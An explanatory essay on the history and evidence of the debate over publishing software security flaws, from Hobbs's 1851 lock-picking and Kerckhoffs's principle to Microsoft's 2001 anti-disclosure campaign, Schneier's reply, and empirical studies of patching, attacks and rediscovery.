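# Security through obscurity and the dispute over publishing software flaws

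## What the argument for secrecy says

Some software mistakes let strangers read, alter or take over what the software should protect. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, flaw or bug, and code or a procedure that uses it is called an exploit. Academics, hobbyists and paid testers find many flaws in products they didn't make, and so do criminals. An honest finder has to decide whom to tell. For decades vendors have argued that telling the public endangers the people who use the product, and some have backed the argument with lawsuits and criminal complaints. Their critics respond that this is "security through obscurity", protection that relies only on attackers not knowing about a design or a flaw. The dispute now also involves companies that build AI models, which set terms for what outsiders may test and publish.

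### Locks in 1851

The dispute over publishing security flaws is older than computers. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, told a group of scientific men at the Great Exhibition in London that every lock made in Britain up to that date was easy to pick. The main account of what followed is *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, an 1853 handbook that George Dodd compiled, Charles Tomlinson revised and edited, and Hobbs corrected. On July 22, before eleven witnesses, Hobbs opened a six-tumbler Chubb lock on the iron door of a Westminster strong-room in 25 minutes. He then opened a padlock that the firm of Bramah had kept for years in its Piccadilly window, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. This took him 51 hours of work over 16 days.

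Hobbs's method required patience more than secret knowledge. A tumbler is a movable piece that blocks the bolt until the key lifts it to exactly the right height. Hobbs put steady pressure on the bolt, felt for the tumbler that the pressure had pinned, and raised it until it came free. The pressure then pinned another tumbler, and he repeated the process until no tumbler blocked the bolt.

A writer in *Fraser's Magazine* complained in November 1852 that Hobbs had taught the trick to every lock-picker in England with the tools and skill to use it, and thought it fortunate for the nation's safes that so few people had known it before. Tomlinson's handbook answered this worry in its opening chapter. It argued that burglars knew a good deal about picking locks long before locksmiths discussed the subject, and that owners needed to hear of any weakness because dishonest people would be the first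 to use it. It also argued that open criticism would push makers to invent better locks. The chapter allowed that harm might follow but claimed that the good would far outweigh it.

Hobbs had a rival lock to sell, so his side had a commercial interest in the argument, but the handbook has some evidence. At least twenty years earlier, a man had advertised in the newspapers that he would pick Bramah locks for owners who had lost their keys, and he could do it almost every time. This threatened Bramah's sales, and within days or weeks an employee named Russell had cut false notches into the lock's sliders to mislead pickers. The picking method later appeared in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, but according to Hobbs and Dodd, the trade paid it very little attention. Chubb brought out three new designs only after Hobbs had opened two famous locks. When Bramah took its window lock apart after the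 contest, it found iron sliders that should have been steel and a keyhole three times too large. Lost sales and public embarrassment seem to have prompted the lockmakers to act when publication alone had not.

The lock's makers also had a fair point. The Exhibition's jury doubted whether picking a lock under conditions a burglar could hardly ever get proved it insecure. The picker had a month alone with the padlock, which few burglars would have.

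### Ciphers in 1883

Thirty years later Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. Most of them concern practical use by telegraph and by tired officers. The cipher must be portable, for instance, and easy to use. The requirement now named after him is that the system must not need secrecy, and that the enemy may capture it without doing any harm. By the system he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, and the correspondents must still keep secret the key, which is a changeable word or number that they share.

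Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many officers carry a codebook, the enemy may capture one in any engagement, so an army that depends on secret codebooks can give them only to its top commanders. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that instructors could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that security must lie in the choice of keys alone and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system".

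Strictly, this rule concerns what a designer should assume, and an owner who follows it may still keep the design secret. Schneier (2002), in *Crypto-Gram*, went further and made it a basic rule to use published, public algorithms.

In the same article, Kerckhoffs also defended exposing weak ciphers already in service. He was amazed that French professors recommended systems that a moderately experienced codebreaker could break in under an hour. He related that during the Russo-Turkish war an enciphered dispatch reached the ministry on a Sunday, when the man in charge of the ciphers was away, and a staff officer read it without the key in a few hours. Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* quotes an English version in which he says he did not believe he was "acting like a bad citizen" in bringing this to light.

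People often confuse the claim that a design should not depend on secrecy with the claim that somebody who knows of a flaw in a product already in use should publish it. A vendor can accept the design rule, publish its source code, and still ask for three months' silence about a particular bug. A flaw is exactly where the product fails Kerckhoffs's test. Until the fix reaches users, they are safe only as long as attackers do not know about the flaw, whether or not anyone intended to rely on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's requirement is advice on how to avoid depending on secrecy in this way, and it does not settle what to do about a flaw that already exists.

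In *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, a draft for the body that sets the internet's technical standards, Bellovin and Bush (2002) cited Kerckhoffs and then argued separately that flaws should be revealed because attackers may know of a problem long before most defenders do. Their example was a weakness in the domain name system, the directory that turns internet names into numerical addresses. They thought such a lag had probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the system.

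### Four premises

The vendors' case against publishing a flaw, of which Microsoft wrote a well-known version in 2001, rests on four premises:

1. Attackers do not already know of the flaw.
2. They will not soon find it for themselves.
3. Attackers gain more from publication than defenders do.
4. The vendor will fix the flaw without public pressure.

Together, the points in favor of secrecy make a serious argument. Finding a flaw in a large program can take a skilled person months, while running somebody else's exploit may take minutes, so publication enables attacks by people who could never have found the flaw. Most customers cannot repair the program themselves, so until a fix exists, publication gives them little more than a warning. The vendor has the code and engineers needed to fix the flaw, and its reputation gives it a reason to do so.

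In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's privacy counselor, offered a way to test this without favoring either side in advance. He asked how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. A military base that reveals its booby traps helps attackers a great deal and its own side hardly at all. Advocates of open-source software, whose code anyone may read, assume the reverse. Disclosure may also help both sides a lot, or neither, and Swire objected that people take a slogan that fits one of these situations and apply it to another.

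The argument for secrecy assumes that attackers don't already know about a flaw, and whether that is true varies from flaw to flaw. A single recorded attack from before publication disproves it for that flaw, and investigators can search old network logs and captured malware once they know what to look for. Confirming that no attacker knew is much harder, because a careful attacker leaves few traces and nobody looks for signs of a flaw they have never heard of. Swire compared attackers with traders in an efficient stock market, where prices reflect new information before most people can profit from it. Attackers that efficient would learn little from publication. Adam Shostack, a security writer, objected on his blog that a trader needs the best information, whereas an attacker needs only enough to start trying. Swire replied that, to the extent Shostack was right, there was less reason to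 keep flaws secret.

The argument for secrecy assumes that attackers will not soon find the flaw. The evidence against this premise is rediscovery, when a second party independently finds the same flaw. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, used the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser but works badly once he has told his friends where it is. Unlike a fortress, a mass-market program is something anyone can buy and attack at home all year. Aitel (2004), arguing with Swire on the Full Disclosure mailing list, held that an attacker can run any program as often as the attack requires. Swire answered that this is not true when the program runs on someone else's machine and the attacker has no continuous access to it.

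Rediscovery matters more the longer a flaw stays unfixed. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a constant 10 percent chance that some attacker finds a given flaw. After *t* years, the chance that at least one has found it is 1 − 0.9^*t*. That is about 2.6 percent if the vendor ships a fix in 90 days, and 41 percent if it leaves the flaw unfixed for five years. The same rate of rediscovery can therefore justify a short period of secrecy but not a long one. The rates measured in later studies vary widely.

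To test who gains more from publication, researchers have to measure its effects on both attackers and defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on flaws released through full and limited disclosure, and found that full disclosure sped up the spread of attacks and raised the risk of a first attack. This is good evidence for the vendors, but it covers only the attackers' gains. Defenders may gain too, since an administrator who knows the details can switch off the vulnerable feature or block the traffic that triggers it, and makers of similar products can check their own code. To refute the premise that attackers gain more, a study would have to show that such measures, along with faster patching, prevented more harm than the extra attacks caused. Mass-market software fits fairly well the conditions under which Swire expected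 defenders to benefit most: a product has many users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and no chain of command can order them to install a defense.

The argument for secrecy assumes that vendors will fix flaws without public pressure. That assumption fails wherever a vendor does nothing for months after a private report, then releases a fix soon after the flaw is published. Dated correspondence can show this. A record of prompt fixes after private reports would support the vendors' case. Vendors have mixed incentives, since a known flaw reduces sales but an unknown one costs them nothing until somebody exploits it. Schneier argued in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that customers need information about flaws to put market pressure on vendors, and Swire expected companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. The locksmiths of 1851 fit this view, although two firms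 in one trade are weak evidence about software.

### The life of one flaw

Suppose a university researcher finds that a specially made attachment lets a stranger take over a mail program with ten million users. In the orderly version of events, knowledge of the flaw spreads like this:

| Step | Who knows of the flaw | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The researcher, and anyone who found it earlier and kept quiet | Every user |
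| Reported | Also the vendor's security staff | Every user |
| Fixed | Also the programmers and testers, and perhaps other firms whose products share the code | Every user |
| Patch released | Also anyone able to work out what the patch changed | Users who have not installed the patch |
| Installed | The same people | A shrinking group of users who have not updated |
| Details published | Anyone who cares to read them | Whoever still has not updated |

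Until the vendor releases the patch, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that no fix for it exists. The patch protects people who install it, but it also helps attackers, who can compare the old program with the new one, find the lines that differ and work back to the flaw, often without any published description. Ordinary users learn only that an update is available. The time they take to install it is called the patch gap. During that time, withholding details about the flaw stops unskilled attackers much more effectively than skilled ones, and it leaves administrators without a reason to install the patch quickly.

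Disclosure policies differ in when, if ever, the technical details of a flaw are published. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes them whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, often with a proof of concept, which is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix, or on an agreed or announced date. The period between the private report and publication is called an embargo. Under permanent secrecy, the details are never published, and the vendor may fix the flaw quietly or leave it unfixed.

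Even Tomlinson's handbook, which praised publicity, withheld details about one lock. Its inventor, E. B. Denison, had told the editor about an extra device that protected the new lock against a thief who could handle it while it was open. Denison was willing to explain the device privately to manufacturers, and a footnote deliberately omitted the thief's method.

Coordinated disclosure rests partly on the vendors' argument that, before a fix exists, attackers may gain more from the details than users do. But a fixed publication date makes sense only if one doubts that every vendor will act without a deadline. The case for waiting is also much weaker if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then mainly keeps the details from the people at risk.

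### Two American laws

Vendors can also take legal action, and two US statutes come up repeatedly. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. It also forbids making or distributing tools designed mainly for that purpose, so it may cover published exploits. The act has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but Swire thought the computer security exception was substantially too narrow.

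The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 forbids obtaining information from a computer by entering it without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. Other provisions cover damage to computers. Violators can be prosecuted or, in some cases, sued by whoever suffered the loss. The CFAA is a concern for researchers who test a company's live website, whereas section 1201 is the main concern for those who take apart a product on their own bench.

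## Microsoft's case against publishing flaws, 2001

In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed the Microsoft team that handled reports of security flaws, asked researchers to stop publishing instructions for attacks. Five worms had spread in the previous year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. A worm is a program that breaks into one computer and then attacks others from it without human help. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) put the damage at billions of dollars. He called the worms' writers criminals and said the security community had handed them "blueprints for building these weapons".

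Culp used "information anarchy" to mean deliberately publishing step-by-step exploit instructions without regard to how people might use them. He said most researchers already told the vendor about a flaw, worked with it on a patch, and then published which products had the flaw, what damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. He approved of this practice. He also accepted tools that check a system for a flaw, provided that only its legitimate administrator could use them. His essay set no date after which the technical details could be published.

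Supporters of full disclosure said that details help administrators protect their systems, persuade them to act, and put pressure on vendors. Culp rejected all three arguments. He said an administrator needs a patch or a change of settings, and can apply it without knowing how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He argued that the worms had spread even though patches existed, so publication had failed to make people install them. If openness about flaws led to attacks, he said, vendors would "have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers". He did not say what those ways were. In an interview the next month, he said that Microsoft wanted self-restraint, not laws against posting exploit code (Lemos 2001, *Security woes*).

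Culp conceded that all complex software has flaws and that Microsoft had to make patching easier. But his aspirin comparison is weaker than it looks, because some defenses depend on the details of an attack. CERT/CC (2001), a center at Carnegie Mellon University that collected reports of flaws and attacks, issued a warning about the Code Red worm. It printed the text that the worm's attack left in a web server's logs so that administrators could recognize an attempt.

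### The five worms

Culp told Lemos that the worms answered the old question about disclosure "with actual data and conclusively". Code Red has the clearest record. On June 18, 2001, Microsoft announced a flaw in its web server software, Internet Information Services (IIS), in *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001). The security firm eEye had found the flaw, and its co-founder Maiffret (2001) posted a fuller account the same day, *All versions of Microsoft Internet Information Services, Remote buffer overflow*, to Bugtraq, the main mailing list for full disclosure. A day later, CERT/CC warned in *CERT Advisory CA-2001-13 Buffer Overflow In IIS Indexing Service DLL* (2001) that anyone could find details on how to build an exploit. By July 6, Greene (2001) reported, a Japanese enthusiast who called himself HighSpeed Junkie had written an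 attack script. The worm appeared on July 12 and a faster version on July 19. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC), the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours.

The table gives the corresponding dates for all five. Most come from CERT/CC, which described the Linux worms in *Widespread Compromises via "ramen" Toolkit* (2001) and *Exploitation of BIND Vulnerabilities* (2001). *Sadmind/IIS Worm Hitting Unpatched Systems* (Bekker, 2001) gave the ages of the patches that Sadmind's victims had not installed.

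| Worm | What it exploited | Fix available | Exploit published or in use | Worm spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramen | Flaws in three Linux programs | By September 2000 for two of them | Attackers were using two of the flaws widely by September 15, 2000 | By January 18, 2001 |
| Lion | Two flaws in BIND, the most common domain name server software | January 29, 2001 | Exploit code was in wide circulation by March 30, 2001 | From mid-February 2001 |
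| Sadmind | One flaw in the Solaris operating system and one in IIS | 1999 for Solaris, October 2000 for IIS | Before the worm, by Culp's account, which gives no date | By May 8, 2001 |
| Code Red | One flaw in IIS | June 18, 2001 | Details on June 18, an attack script by July 6, 2001 | From July 12, 2001 |
| Nimda | Flaws in IIS and Internet Explorer, and back doors left by earlier worms | Before the worm; October 2000 for the IIS flaw it shared with Sadmind | Before the worm, by Culp's account, which gives no date | By September 18, 2001 |

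Culp was right that patches came before the worms. No worm in the table used a zero-day, so the damage fell on machines whose owners had not installed an available fix. But his claim that vendors had delivered the patches "long before" anyone built the worms is much more accurate for some worms than for others. Solaris administrators had about two years to patch, IIS administrators had 24 days before Code Red appeared, and BIND administrators had two or three weeks before the first reports of Lion.

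These dates count against a simple version of either side's case. Coordinated disclosure did not prevent Code Red, since eEye and Microsoft had released their advisories on the same day. Publishing the details did not get the patches installed either. But the existence of a patch does not clear the publishers of blame. If many owners take months to install it, they depend on attackers being slow too, and a published exploit saves attackers the work of writing one.

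Culp said that some of the worms used the published techniques, down to identical code and file names. Independent evidence supports copying in the Linux worms. *Ramen Linux Worm Propagation* described Ramen as several known exploits and tools joined by scripts, and CERT/CC found that Lion ran a separate exploit program against each server it reached. Four months before Ramen, *CERT IN-2000-10* (Houle, 2000) had announced widespread exploitation of two of the flaws Ramen used, so attackers were already breaking into machines through them without a worm.

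Researchers disagreed about Code Red even at the time. On August 10, two months before Culp's essay, Richard Smith of the Privacy Foundation blamed eEye in a post on Bugtraq. Smith thought the firm should have given the details only to Microsoft and told the public where to get the patch, as Microsoft's own advisory had. Ryan, in *Can we afford full disclosure of security holes?*, replied that the worm's code showed its author needed no help. He added that if the advisory had been much use to attackers, Bugtraq would have filled with exploits the next day. HighSpeed Junkie's script took up to 18 days to appear, which suggests that writing an exploit from the advisory still took work. The delay doesn't show whether the worm's author started from the advisory, the script or the patch.

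Smith also blamed eEye for publishing a detailed analysis of the worm itself, which he thought had let someone produce the more aggressive version (PCWorld, *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*, 2001). The timing makes this possible but not very likely. Permeh and Maiffret posted *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm* (2001) at 05:40 UTC on July 19, and CAIDA, a group that measures internet traffic, dated the faster version to about 10:00 UTC the same morning. The change was small, since the original worm picked its targets from the same "random" list on every machine and the new one did not. But whoever wrote the worm could have noticed that fault without eEye.

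For some flaws, Culp's line between describing a flaw and teaching an attack is hard to draw. Sadmind and Nimda both exploited an IIS flaw that let an attacker run commands by requesting a specially formed web address, so a precise description of the flaw comes close to being the exploit. The server logs that CERT/CC (2001) printed for Sadmind show such addresses. Nimda did not always need this flaw, because it also looked for back doors, hidden entrances that Sadmind and a later Code Red worm had left on the machines they infected (CERT/CC, 2001).

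The worms support Culp's claim that published exploits can help attackers, most clearly in the cases of Ramen and Lion. They can't show that publication does more harm than good, although he told Lemos they did. He picked five cases that ended badly. A fair test would also include flaws whose details were published without a worm following, and flaws whose finders kept the details quiet. Researchers later ran such tests statistically.

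### Schneier's reply

Schneier answered in his newsletter on November 15. He described the danger from a flaw as a curve over time and called the area under it the "window of exposure". The danger is slight while nobody knows of the flaw and grows as word spreads. It jumps when somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit the flaw. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many machines stay unpatched. He did not blame administrators for this, since there were too many patches and vendors had tested many of them poorly. Both sides of the dispute wanted to shrink the area under the curve, either by keeping flaws secret, which might delay the tool, or by publishing them, which might speed up the patch.

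Schneier thought publication worked better because of how vendors had behaved without it. In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws reported them quietly. After 1988 they could send them to CERT, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published only once a fix existed. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry, and by his account many flaws stayed unfixed for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who planned to publish, or smeared those who announced a flaw even when they left out the details. Full disclosure grew out of frustration with this, and vendors then began to fix flaws quickly.

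He also explained that a vague warning was not enough, because a vendor can deny a flaw that nobody has described, or call it theoretical if nobody has shown working code. He accused Microsoft of doing both. Demonstration code also lets outsiders check that a patch fixes the flaw.

Schneier was describing a change he had watched happen, and he gave no counts or dates for how long vendors took to fix flaws before and after it. Brian Martin, a security writer who used the name Jericho, compared two specific repair times in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue* (Jericho, 2001). He noted that Microsoft took two days to fix a serious flaw in its Passport sign-in service after the researcher Marc Slemko published it, but had taken ten weeks over another patch, which then crashed some customers' machines. The contrast suggests that publication led to faster repairs,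 but Passport ran on Microsoft's own servers, so the company could switch it off and repair it centrally, while the slower patch had to work on computers that Microsoft did not control.

Schneier agreed with more of Culp's essay than his tone suggested. He called it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits, and he opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. He wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice and then publish on the announced date. He and Culp mainly disagreed about whether vendors could be trusted without pressure and about proof-of-concept code, which Schneier thought researchers should be free to write and share. He wrote that there would be "a powerful argument for secrecy" if vendors accepted that a flaw grows more dangerous the longer it goes unfixed, and acted on it. He noted that Culp's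 essay contained no promise to fix reported flaws quickly.

Other critics doubted that anyone could keep the details from attackers. Jericho pointed out that intruders had stolen exploit information from vendors, and that employees with access to it had leaked it or used it themselves. In The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability*, Richard Forno, a security executive, said that many administrators had used eEye's details to watch their networks and prepare for Code Red. This contradicts Culp, who denied that such details helped defenders, but Forno gave no figures.

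### A thirty-day silence

Microsoft had by then turned Culp's essay into a policy. On November 8 it and five security companies, BindView, Foundstone, Guardent, @stake and Internet Security Systems, announced a coalition against full disclosure. Under its rules, as Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, a member's first public advisory on a flaw would leave out demonstration code and exploit details, and a fuller notice could follow thirty days later. This was milder than the essay, which gave no date after which such details could be published. The thirty days began when the flaw was first made public, so their purpose was to give users time to install the patch, and the rules did not limit how long a vendor could take to write one.

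The rule would have had mixed results against the five worms. It would have covered the first reports of Lion. The thirty days would have ended on July 18 for Code Red, after the worm appeared but the day before its largest outbreak. Ramen, Sadmind and Nimda relied mainly on flaws that had been public for months, so at best the rule would have delayed the exploits they used.

During the thirty days, members could still share the details with law enforcement, one another, and clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Elias Levy, who had run Bugtraq, called this "an information cartel" in which security firms would sell early knowledge that the public could not get. Levy worked for the company that hosted Bugtraq, so he had a commercial interest too. Jericho asked what users should do if attacks began four days after somebody reported a flaw to Microsoft. He argued that without a patch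 or any details, they could protect themselves only by disconnecting. He also pointed out that the researcher Rain Forest Puppy had published a disclosure policy, RFPolicy, in June 2000, with contributions from Chris Wysopal of @stake, the chief architect of the coalition's plan.

Wysopal wanted the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, to adopt rules as strict for vendors as for researchers. He and Steve Christey of the research organization MITRE submitted a draft in February 2002, but withdrew it the next month after members objected that the subject was outside the task force's technical work. The coalition became the Organization for Internet Safety later that year and published voluntary guidelines in 2003.

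### Oracle's license argument, 2015

Culp wanted researchers to keep looking for flaws and reporting them. In August 2015 Mary Ann Davidson, the chief security officer of the database company Oracle, objected to customers looking for flaws in its software. In a blog post titled "No, You Really Can't", she told them to stop reverse engineering it (working back from the finished program to see how it operates), mainly because their license agreement forbade it. She added that Oracle checked its own code and did not need customers to do so. Oracle soon removed the post and said that it did not reflect the company's beliefs.

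A license argument applies even to a customer who reports a flaw to Oracle privately and tells nobody else, so it does not depend on publication doing harm. A license also restrains only people who care about keeping their agreements. A criminal with a copy of the program can take it apart anyway, so enforcing the license would reduce the number of honest people looking for flaws and leave the number of attackers about the same.

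## Studies of attacks, patching and rediscovery

Culp based his argument on five worms, and Schneier based his on his memory of how vendors had behaved. Economists and computer scientists later collected records on hundreds and then thousands of flaws. They timed vendors' repairs, counted attacks, and looked for flaws that two people had found independently. Their figures cover only the period before AI systems began finding bugs in large numbers, but they are a fairer test of the argument for secrecy than hand-picked examples.

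### Whether publication speeds up repairs

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to test whether publishing flaws makes vendors patch them sooner. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor 137 percent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The revised journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reported that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

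These estimates support Schneier's account and count against the premise that vendors need no public pressure. Vendors also responded to danger, patching severe flaws sooner than minor ones. Open-source developers released patches faster than closed-source vendors. Vendors were faster to patch flaws that CERT/CC had handled, possibly because the center had better contacts with them and supplied a useful analysis. A trusted go-between may also speed up repairs.

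However, nobody assigned flaws to publication or secrecy at random. Publication would look less effective than it is if finders published because the vendor had already stalled, and more effective if they mostly published flaws that were easy to fix. The flaws date from 2001 to 2003, according to Shape of Code (2016), a blog that replotted the data. Microsoft adopted a monthly patch schedule only in October 2003, and a vendor with a fixed schedule may react differently to publication.

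Faster repairs can still leave users worse off. Suppose a vendor would take 100 days to fix a flaw kept secret, but 71 days if it were published. Secrecy would expose users for 100 days to any attacker who had found the flaw independently, while publication would expose them for 71 days to every attacker who read about it. Which is safer depends on how many attacks each would produce.

### Attacks on decoy computers

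Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots (decoy computers with no legitimate use) during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public catalogue and searched the recorded traffic for patterns that mark an attempt to exploit each one. They called a flaw secret until somebody published or patched it. Because they searched old recordings, they could find attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

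They began with a model of an attacker who wants to make a profit. Suppose the attacker tries *k* machines at random, a share *n* of all machines has the flaw, and the owners of a share *θ* have patched. The attacker can then expect *kn*(1 − *θ*) successes. If each success is worth *ρ*, each attempt costs *c*, and writing or obtaining the exploit costs *C*₀, then

profit = *ρkn*(1 − *θ*) − *ck* − *C*₀.

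Publication lowers *C*₀ and makes more attackers aware of the flaw, but it may also lower *n* because users take precautions. A patch raises *θ* but can also lower *C*₀ by showing attackers where the flaw is. The model therefore can't predict whether attacks will rise or fall.

The recordings from these machines show attacks on only 44 of the 328 flaws, whether before or after publication. But some attackers did not wait for publication. The study found attacks on 28 percent of the secret flaws, 22 percent of those published without a patch, and 9 percent of those with a patch. A search pattern can match an attack on an older, similar flaw, so a few of the attacks on secret flaws may be false matches. Even so, the premise that attackers do not already know of a flaw looks unsafe.

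The effect of publication is harder to determine from this study. The researchers compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that stayed secret. They also ran a regression that gave each flaw its own baseline. The table shows both results in attacks per machine per day, along with a corrected version of the first result.

| Event | Comparison of changes, as printed | The same, with one sign corrected | Regression |
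|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a secret flaw | +0.74 | about +0.25 | +0.11 |
| The vendor patches a published flaw | −0.48 | about 0 | +0.17 |
| The vendor patches a secret flaw | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

In the paper's figures, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated harm from publication by two-thirds and eliminates the estimated benefit of patching a published flaw. Attacks still appear to increase after publication under both methods, but the margins of error are wide, and a single period with many attacks can change the averages a great deal.

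Arora and colleagues also reported that the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without a patch. They concluded that patches help attackers write exploits. This is plausible, but the same table shows no attack on a published, unpatched flaw younger than 95 days, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 40. Honeypots mostly attract crude, automated attacks, and the study counted attempts without measuring damage.

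### Attacks on company networks

Records from working businesses avoid some of these problems. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008), in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, used 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007. The alerts came from systems that look for signs of known attacks in the network traffic of several thousand clients of the security firm SecureWorks. The study tested whether attacks differ when a finder sells the flaw to iDefense or the Zero Day Initiative. These programs pay the finder, inform the vendor privately, and give their own subscribers early protection. Critics feared that attackers might work out the flaw from this protection.

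Of 1,252 flaws with full data, attackers exploited 153, about 12 percent. Selling a flaw to a program made no clear difference to whether anyone ever exploited it, but it did seem to delay exploitation. The risk of exploitation for a sold flaw was about a quarter of that for other flaws in the first week after publication, and a little under half in the first month. Neither figure meets the usual standard of statistical significance, and attackers exploited only 39 flaws in the first week. There is firmer evidence that sold flaws led to fewer alerts, about 28 percent fewer per day. In the final version of the study, published in 2012, Ransbotham and colleagues also reported a lower risk of exploitation for sold flaws.

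These results favor a period of private notice, but they don't show whether permanent secrecy works, because every flaw in the data eventually became public. The programs also bought different kinds of flaws than the ones finders gave away. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences, such as how hard a flaw was to exploit, but buyers may have known things about a flaw that no database records.

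In the 2008 figures, a flaw was also about 2.4 times as likely to be exploited if a detection pattern for it existed when it became public. Ransbotham and colleagues saw this as some evidence that attackers study such patterns, but security firms may instead write patterns first for the flaws they expect attackers to use. Flaws that had a patch ready at publication carried about half the risk of exploitation, so whatever attackers learned from patches did not seem to outweigh the protection in this data.

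*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study by Ransbotham and Mitra, found that full disclosure sped up attacks. On an LSE business blog, they added that the total number of attacks at the 960 firms they studied was about the same under full disclosure as under limited disclosure. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started and stopped sooner. Ransbotham and Mitra inferred that defenders had reacted faster, and declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better.

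An equal number of attacks can still do unequal harm, because early attacks reach more undefended machines. The 960 firms had also installed attack-detection systems, which most households and small businesses don't have. Ransbotham and Mitra warned that poorer and less sophisticated users might suffer more.

### Attacks before anyone published

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş looked for attacks that exploited flaws not yet publicly known. They searched records that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers, checking whether malicious files that analysts had linked to particular flaws had reached any computer before those flaws were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited early, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as zero-days. On average, the attacks had gone on for 312 days before the flaws became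 public.

Once the flaws were public, the number of attacks on them grew by as much as 100,000 times. This is the strongest figure in the vendors' favor, though the same study also provides some of the best evidence against them. Most of the early attacks hit few machines, so for most users the danger began when the flaw became public. The few people whom skilled attackers had chosen as targets went ten months without a warning while the flaw was kept secret.

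The method misses attacks that leave no recognizable file, so there were probably more than 18 such flaws. Bilge and Dumitraş also started from flaws that attackers were known to have used, so a vendor can't use their results to estimate how likely it is that attackers already know about a flaw just reported to it privately.

A patch protects only the people who install it. Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, tracked a set of web servers after a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL became public in July 2002. In *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003), he reported that more than two-thirds were still vulnerable two weeks later. More administrators installed the patch in September, after a worm exploited the flaw. The threat of attack evidently persuaded some who had not acted on the patch announcement. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit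 development* describes a study covering 15 months. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them for about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead for six. The timing of published exploit code could give either side the advantage.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla went on to ask, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), whether honest researchers should look for flaws at all. He compared what happens when a researcher finds a flaw with what would have happened otherwise. Publishing a flaw along with its patch exposes everyone who doesn't install the patch, but it protects those who do from an attacker who might have found the flaw later. If a program has so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one, attackers would never have exploited most of the flaws that researchers publish.

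Finding and fixing flaws could still be worthwhile if it gradually left fewer of them. Rescorla looked for this decline in public records and saw little sign that products improved. Arora and colleagues summarize him as arguing that the benefits of disclosure did not outweigh its drawbacks. This argument is more radical than Culp's, since Culp wanted researchers to keep looking for flaws and to report them.

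Andy Ozment, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, replied the same year in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. Using Microsoft's security bulletins, which name the people who reported each flaw, he found that just under 8 percent of the flaws he examined had more than one independent finder. The true figure must be higher, because the bulletins leave out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. He also studied an old release of the OpenBSD operating system and found that its flaws did seem to be running out. Rescorla's doubt may therefore apply only to some programs, depending on how many flaws remain and how fast new code adds more.

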